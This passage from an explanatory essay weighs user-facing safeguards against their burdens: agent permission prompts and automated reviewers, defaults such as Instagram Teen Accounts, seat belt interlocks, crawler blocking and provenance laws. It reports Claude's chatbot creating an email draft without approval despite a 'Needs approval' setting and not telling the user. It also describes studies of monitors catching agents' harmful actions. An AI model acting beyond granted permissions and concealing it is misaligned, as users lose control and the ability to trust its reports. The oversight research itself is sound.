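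Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed a prompt for such cases. It repeats the user's original restriction, lists the exact file and recipient, and states the combined effect of the steps so far, here that the agent built the attachment from individual invoice rows. The prompt leaves the decision to the user, who can open the records behind that statement. The software compiles these records by tracking which files were used to make which others, without relying on the agent's own account.

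The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt, twenty people to each. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
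| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Harmful approvals fell by a further eight points when the same facts were arranged around the consequence, but the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 points better to 4 points worse, so the arrangement may not have affected approvals. People decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log. When the harm depended on a chain of several files, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either version.

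A developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes a day on the consequence version. If a sandbox cut that to 16 prompts, she would spend about nine minutes. Better prompts are therefore practical only after something else has removed most of the requests. People may also read them less carefully in real use, because harmful requests are far rarer than in the study, where half were harmful.

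A wrong summary could also mislead a user who trusts it. The researchers separately tested the monitor that would write the summaries, and it detected 89.2% of 120 harmful requests. When the monitor could block actions without asking anyone, it cut the harmful actions that one agent carried out from 52 in 120 runs to six, while the harmless tasks the agent completed fell only from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software decide the clear cases and asking a person about those where its evidence is incomplete. This avoids the weakness in Yan's second design if the prompt tells the user what is missing.

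### What users no longer see

The main objection to removing prompts is that people no longer see the decisions made on their behalf. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the commercial agents mostly offered either frequent prompts or automated review with little transparency or control.

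Their clearest example is Claude's chatbot, which created an email draft without asking even though the connected tool was set to "Needs approval". It did not tell the user that it had approved the action itself. Users could prevent this only by cutting off the tool entirely. Codex gave users a visible switch for automated review, though it applied to every tool in a session or to none. Claude Code users can also turn automated review off, so the objection is strongest against reviewers that work without the user's knowledge.

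Prompts do not guarantee control either. Yan's participants felt equally in control under all three designs, including the one that stopped the least overreach. A developer who approves a hundred commands by reflex makes almost none of those decisions herself, even though she sees them all. She would probably learn more from a short list of what the reviewer blocked and why. But she would read it after the work was done, so she would be correcting mistakes instead of preventing them.

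Delegating routine decisions may also make people less attentive to the rest. In the survey of 203 developers, Wu and colleagues found that those who gave their agents more autonomy also more often approved requests without close review. People who care less about reviewing may choose more autonomy, so the survey can't show that one causes the other. But a company that removes most prompts can't assume that users will read the remaining ones carefully.

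### Where a person should still check

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. A mistake there can cost far more than $4,900, the loss at which careful reading becomes worthwhile in the example, and the developer often can't undo it. If she switches to manual approval only for this work, as the engineer at Gusto does, she gets few enough requests to read them properly.

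Some users also exclude messages to other people from automated review. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses automated review for all his coding but approves each comment himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code. A manager at Garner Health has set the reviewer not to approve emails or chat messages. Vorwerck chose these customers to promote the product, so we can't tell from them how common such exceptions are. The exceptions are sound, though, because an automated reviewer can check whether a message leaks a secret but has much less information about how a colleague will take it.

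Some actions are so dangerous that neither the user's approval at a prompt nor the reviewer's approval should be enough. Claude Code's reviewer never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a developer who wants to do so has to leave automated review or run the command herself. Nuro's engineers block the most destructive deletion commands in their settings, so that no later decision can allow them. OpenAI combines these approaches for its own staff. It runs Codex in a sandbox with automated review, allows expected network destinations, blocks those it has ruled out, and requires approval to contact unfamiliar ones.

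## Defaults, mandates and moving the cost to the provider

An OpenAI employee who runs Codex does not have to work out which network destinations are too dangerous, because the company has already blocked them. Companies and lawmakers can relieve users of the burden of other safeguards in a similar way. They can turn a safeguard on by default, as Google did with MFA and Anthropic did with automated review in Claude Code, so that only people who do not want it have to act. They can require it, so that users cannot opt out. Or they can give the work to somebody better placed to do it, such as a phone maker whose camera app signs every photo.

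A default spares the user the setup and the decision, but not the burden of using the safeguard each time. A requirement removes none of these burdens and may add others.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This party, the cheapest cost avoider, then has a reason to prevent accidents whenever prevention costs less than the accidents do. A judge or legislator only has to identify who is in the best position to work out how much prevention is right.

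Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has a million account holders, each with a 1% yearly risk of a takeover that would cost $500. Together they lose $5 million a year. Typing a code twice a day would take about $20 million worth of their time. The service could instead spend $2 million a year checking every sign-in for signs of a thief, which would prevent 70% of the losses, or $3.5 million. It can clearly prevent losses more cheaply than its customers can. But while customers bear the losses, the service would be spending $2 million to save their money. If it had to refund them, the checks would save it $1.5 million more than they cost.

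Moving the work to the provider is therefore unlikely to succeed unless the provider also bears the loss. American banks have to refund most stolen money, which gives them a reason to look for fraud themselves, but no one compensates an illustrator whose clients have switched to imitations.

Calabresi's idea fits some of these safeguards badly. The AI company that collects the illustrator's pictures could leave them out at little expense, but she would first have to find out which company trained on them and then prove what she lost. A signed photograph has no single cheapest avoider, because any of several companies can break the chain of signatures. With agents, the user often has the information needed to judge an action. Automated review can detect that a command deletes a branch, but only the developer knows whether she wanted to delete it.

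### How strong defaults are

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared an option that people had to opt into with the same option applied unless they opted out. On average, the default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 sets where people chose yes or no, preselecting an option raised the share who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

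The effect varied widely. It was positive and statistically significant in 46 data sets, indistinguishable from zero in ten and negative in two, and about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Defaults worked better for consumer decisions than for environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. The team checked whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. If anything, larger effects were missing, but the team warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

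To examine that variation, White and colleagues (2021) tested in *The Limits of Defaults* whether the effect of a default depends on how long people have to decide. In four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, defaults that favoured the desired action had a larger advantage when people had to choose quickly. When people had more time, the advantage was trivial or absent.

Users have plenty of time to reconsider a safeguard that is turned on by default. A registered organ donor gives up nothing from day to day and so has no reason to revisit the choice, but someone enrolled in MFA has a new reason to turn it off every time she is in a hurry. Even the average default effect of 27 points would only raise MFA use among Twitter users from its 2020 level of 2.3% to less than 30%.

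### Instagram before and after the default

Instagram, which Meta owns, first offered teenagers its Take a Break feature as an option, then made it a default on all teen accounts in late 2024. The feature suggests that a user pause after a set time in the app. Michigan Public (2026) reported that prosecutors at an August 2026 trial in Oakland, California, showed an internal document that put early use among teenagers at only 1.8%. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that the later default made this figure "entirely moot".

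He is right about uptake, but the more important measure is how many teenagers put the phone down when the message appears. They can dismiss it as quickly as a developer approves a command. Mosseri said that the pop-ups had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped".

Parental supervision, which lets a parent see and limit what a teenager does in the app, remained optional. The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them*, as quoted by Social Media Today, cited anonymous people familiar with the matter. They said that under 10% of Instagram's teenagers had supervision switched on at the end of 2022, and that only a single-digit percentage of those teenagers' parents had changed any settings. Together, these figures mean that parents had adjusted the settings of fewer than one teenager in a hundred.

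Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) reports that the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year but gives neither the number nor the share. According to SBS, Mosseri could not recall in court whether Meta had ever disclosed what percentage of teen accounts had parental controls turned on, and he admitted that it had not disclosed the low uptake of its optional features.

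Teen Accounts, launched in September 2024, automatically apply restrictions such as private profiles and limits on who can contact a teenager. In April 2025 Meta announced that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 had kept these restrictions. Comparing this with the figure of under 10% for supervision exaggerates how well defaults work. Supervision needs a parent to act, while teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, so for them Teen Accounts are closer to a requirement than to a default. Meta's percentage leaves out 16- and 17-year-olds, who can change the settings themselves and would show how well a true default holds. It also leaves out children who registered with an adult's birthday and whom Meta has not caught.

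Staying in the restrictions doesn't guarantee protection either. In 2025 Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group, worked with the whistleblower Arturo Béjar and organisations founded by bereaved parents to test 47 of Instagram's 53 listed safety tools for teenagers. About 64% of the tools had disappeared, did not work or were very easy to get round, according to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*. The testers are critics of Meta and the 97% figure comes from Meta, but both findings could be true. Nearly all the younger teenagers may be staying in restrictions that work less well than described.

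### The car that would not start

By 1968 all new American cars had to have seat belts, but only 1% to 6% of drivers in cars built from 1968 to 1971 wore both the lap and the shoulder belt. From January 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required a light and a buzzer that went on for at least a minute if people in the front seats were unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt permanently fastened behind the seat or by knotting it so that it could not retract.

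The agency answered with the ignition interlock, which from 15 August 1973 kept new cars without automatic protection from starting unless the people in front had fastened their belts. A sensor in the seat detected when somebody sat down, and the belt had to be pulled out or buckled after that, so people could no longer get around the system by leaving the belt fastened behind the seat. NHTSA meant the interlock as a stopgap until air bags were ready.

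NHTSA did little testing before it issued the interlock rule. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review that Congress requested, found only one earlier study that the agency had funded, which used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50% with a buzzer and 56% with the interlock, but the difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

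For *Safety Belt Interlock System*, Westefeld and Phillips (1975) had observers on street corners in 19 cities check belt use in nearly 30,000 cars from the 1974 model year, which had the interlock. In February 1974, 64% of the people in the front seats wore both belts. By November, 41% did. In 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer, the figure never rose above about 6%.

Telephone interviews with 2,226 owners and drivers of 1974 cars explain much of the fall. One driver in three reported that somebody had disabled the interlock, most often by pulling the plug on the seat sensor. Another 13% left it working but got round it on some trips by buckling the belt behind their backs, hooking it to the door handle, or reaching in to start the engine before sitting down. The most common complaints were that belts were uncomfortable, inconvenient or unnecessary on short trips. Nineteen per cent of drivers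 also reported a malfunction, most commonly a car that refused to start with the belts fastened, and about half of them were still driving with the fault.

Most drivers (59%) viewed the system unfavourably, and some wrote to Congress. The *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* became law on 27 October 1974, fourteen months after the requirement took effect. They prohibited any federal standard that required an interlock or a buzzer lasting longer than eight seconds. The U.S. Code still bars NHTSA from requiring an interlock.

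Judged by belt use alone, the interlock had some success. Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, found that by June 1975 the share wearing both belts in 1974 cars had dropped to 35%, still more than ten times the 3% in 1973 cars. Some of that gain came from the 1974 cars' new one-piece belt, which joined the lap and shoulder straps. The replacement that Congress permitted, a light and a chime of four to eight seconds, had almost no effect on belt use. In a test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with the short reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% with no reminder.

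Drivers who disabled the interlock gave up only their own protection, but those who wrote to Congress ended the requirement for everybody. Faulty interlocks added to the opposition, because a car that wouldn't start for a belted driver angered people who had no objection to belts. A safeguard's designer has to consider the risk of repeal as well as the risk that individual users will abandon it.

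### Belt laws and air bags

Ten years later, states began to require seat belt use by law. New York was first, in 1984, and by 1992 another 41 states and the District of Columbia had followed. Observed use rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992 and 75% in 2002. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) reports 91.3%.

Seat belt laws required the same thing of drivers as the interlock, a few seconds and some discomfort. But a law can't malfunction and strand a driver, and it doesn't physically stop her from moving the car across a yard unbelted. It works through the chance of a fine, so enforcement matters. In 2002, belt use was 80% in places where police could stop a car for an unworn belt alone and 69% in the other states. In 2025, NHTSA still found higher use under the stricter laws. States with fines and court costs of $30 or more had belt use six percentage points higher than states with lower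 fines and costs.

By 1984 belts were also better designed, and more people believed in them. An interlock introduced then might have met less resistance, so the comparison doesn't prove that laws work better than devices. Advertising alone had done little in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but well-publicised enforcement campaigns and stricter laws together accounted for much of the rise in belt use in the 1990s.

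Car makers had a financial reason to favour these laws. In 1984 the federal government ordered them to phase in automatic protection, meaning air bags or belts that closed by themselves, but offered to drop the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. The industry founded an organisation to lobby for the laws. According to the Transportation Research Board, the campaign spread belt laws across nearly the whole country, but too few passed in time to cancel the order. Had the plan worked, drivers would still have had to buckle their own belts, and the makers would have avoided the expense of automatic protection.

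Air bags show what the other allocation buys. They ask nothing of the driver, but on their own they cut deaths by only about 10%, while belts cut the risk of death in the front seats of a car by about 45%. With the formula used earlier for a whole population:

- Belts at 1984 levels of use: 0.14 × 0.45 = 6%
- Belts at 2002 levels of use: 0.75 × 0.45 = 34%
- Air bags in every car: 1.00 × 0.10 = 10%

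Airbags, which require no effort from the driver, provide more protection overall than seat belts only while fewer than about 22% of people wear belts. Belts do far better as use rises. The real threshold is higher than 22%, because people who skip belts crash more. In 2002 a quarter of drivers and front passengers were unbelted, but nearly 60% of the drivers in high-speed fatal crashes were. The manufacturer could prevent part of the harm at lower cost, but the two seconds a driver spends buckling up remained the best protection against the rest, and modern cars have both airbags and belts.

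### Blocking crawlers on the website owner's behalf

Cloudflare, an American internet company, can protect creators without effort on their part, much as a car maker protects drivers by fitting an air bag. About a fifth of all websites route their traffic through its network, so it can block crawlers before they reach those sites. From September 2024 its customers could block AI crawlers with one click, and more than a million did. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare made blocking the default for new sites, whose owners can choose to let the crawlers in. Unlike a robots.txt request, a block works even if the crawler's operator doesn't comply.

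*Somesite I Used To Crawl* also tested blocking of this kind and found it reliable and comprehensive. The paper judged it the strongest protection available to artists, but very few sites used it at the time. Making it the default addresses that low uptake and reaches people who have never heard of robots.txt.

Cloudflare's default doesn't reach most artists. Sites that had joined Cloudflare earlier kept their settings. An artist whose portfolio sits on a hosting service depends on what the host has chosen, as she does with robots.txt, and neither she nor Cloudflare controls pictures on social media. Blocking also doesn't undo any collection that crawlers did before.

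Cloudflare can also block only the crawlers it recognises. In August 2025 it accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers as ordinary browsers to get past such blocks, which Perplexity disputed. Google that year used one crawler for both its search index and the AI summaries above its results, so blocking it would also have removed a site from search, where the illustrator needs clients to find her.

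Even with these gaps, the default compares well with cloaking. Unlike Glaze, a block takes none of the artist's time and applies to every picture on the site, including those the artist never cloaked, so it is worth having even if it often fails. Cloaking is still useful because it stays with a picture that is copied to sites without a block.

### Legal duties to mark content and keep its history

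A legislature can make a platform preserve a photographer's signature, which she can't do herself. Two sets of rules now require companies to do parts of this work.

| Who has to act | What they must do | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI generators, European Union | Mark output in a form that software can detect | 2 August 2026 |
| Makers of generators with over a million monthly users, California | Embed hidden data on origin and offer a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
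| Large online platforms, California | Show users the data on a file's origin and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
| Makers of new cameras and phones, California | Offer hidden data on origin, switched on by default | 1 January 2028 |

The European duty comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Companies asked for more time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a February 2027 deadline for generators already on the market, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2026 instead. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. Amendments signed in October 2025 postponed its start from January to August 2026 and added the duties for platforms and device makers.

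Article 50 does little for a photographer with a real picture, since it concerns artificial content. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, which should cover removing a speck of dust, although toolmakers and regulators will have to agree on where standard editing ends. California law addresses her problem more directly. From January, it will prohibit large platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data from uploads.

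A platform might argue that it doesn't "knowingly" delete data when an automatic compression step removes it, but after several years of published tests, it would find it hard to plead ignorance. The law applies to only one group of companies in one state, so it can't fix every step between camera and reader. But it covers a step that the photographer can't control, and it requires nothing extra from her.

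### What users still pay

A provider that takes over the work usually passes on the expense. The service in the invented example would probably recover its $2 million by charging each customer $2 more. That is much less than $20 worth of typing, but everybody pays it, including people who faced little risk and would have typed nothing. A requirement spreads costs in the same way.

Users also bear the consequences when the provider makes a mistake. A new Cloudflare customer who wants AI search engines to recommend her shop may not realise that the default keeps some of them out. LAist reports that Instagram asks teenagers who want to pass as adults for a video selfie or an identity document. An adult whom Instagram mistakes for a teenager would presumably face the same demand. These errors are harder to notice than a prompt, or than a car that would not start for a belted driver in 1974, because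 the user often doesn't know that anyone made a decision.

People also object to losing the choice, even when the safeguard is good for them. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over measures that forced them to act, such as interlocks or fines. Defaults address this objection only if users know the default exists and can easily find out how to change it. Otherwise, defaults work much like requirements, but are adopted with less debate.

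Finally, the provider may choose the default that suits it. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults have a stronger effect when people see them as advice, so a company its users trust can steer them more easily, whether or not that helps them. Cloudflare launched its blocking alongside a marketplace where AI companies pay for access and Cloudflare handles the payments, so it benefits when crawlers need permission. According to *Inside Meta's Global Playbook for Fighting Child Safety Laws* (2026), by the Tech Transparency Project, an advocacy group critical of Meta, the company has told parents in Australia that its supervision tools protect children better than a legal ban would. Child-safety campaigners object that such tools leave parents to do the platform's job.

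On 2 December 2026 Instagram gave American teenagers a way to opt out of its algorithm, as the first step in a settlement over social media harms (Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). The algorithm stays on for anyone who does nothing. If the 1.8% who used the optional Take a Break feature is any guide, few teenagers will opt out. Turning the algorithm off by default might have changed what most of them see.

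Outsiders can judge such choices only if someone independent measures the results. We know that seat belt use fell from 64% to 35% because the government paid observers to stand at junctions and look into cars. For Teen Accounts, the public has a retention figure that Meta chose to publish, and it covers the age group least able to leave.
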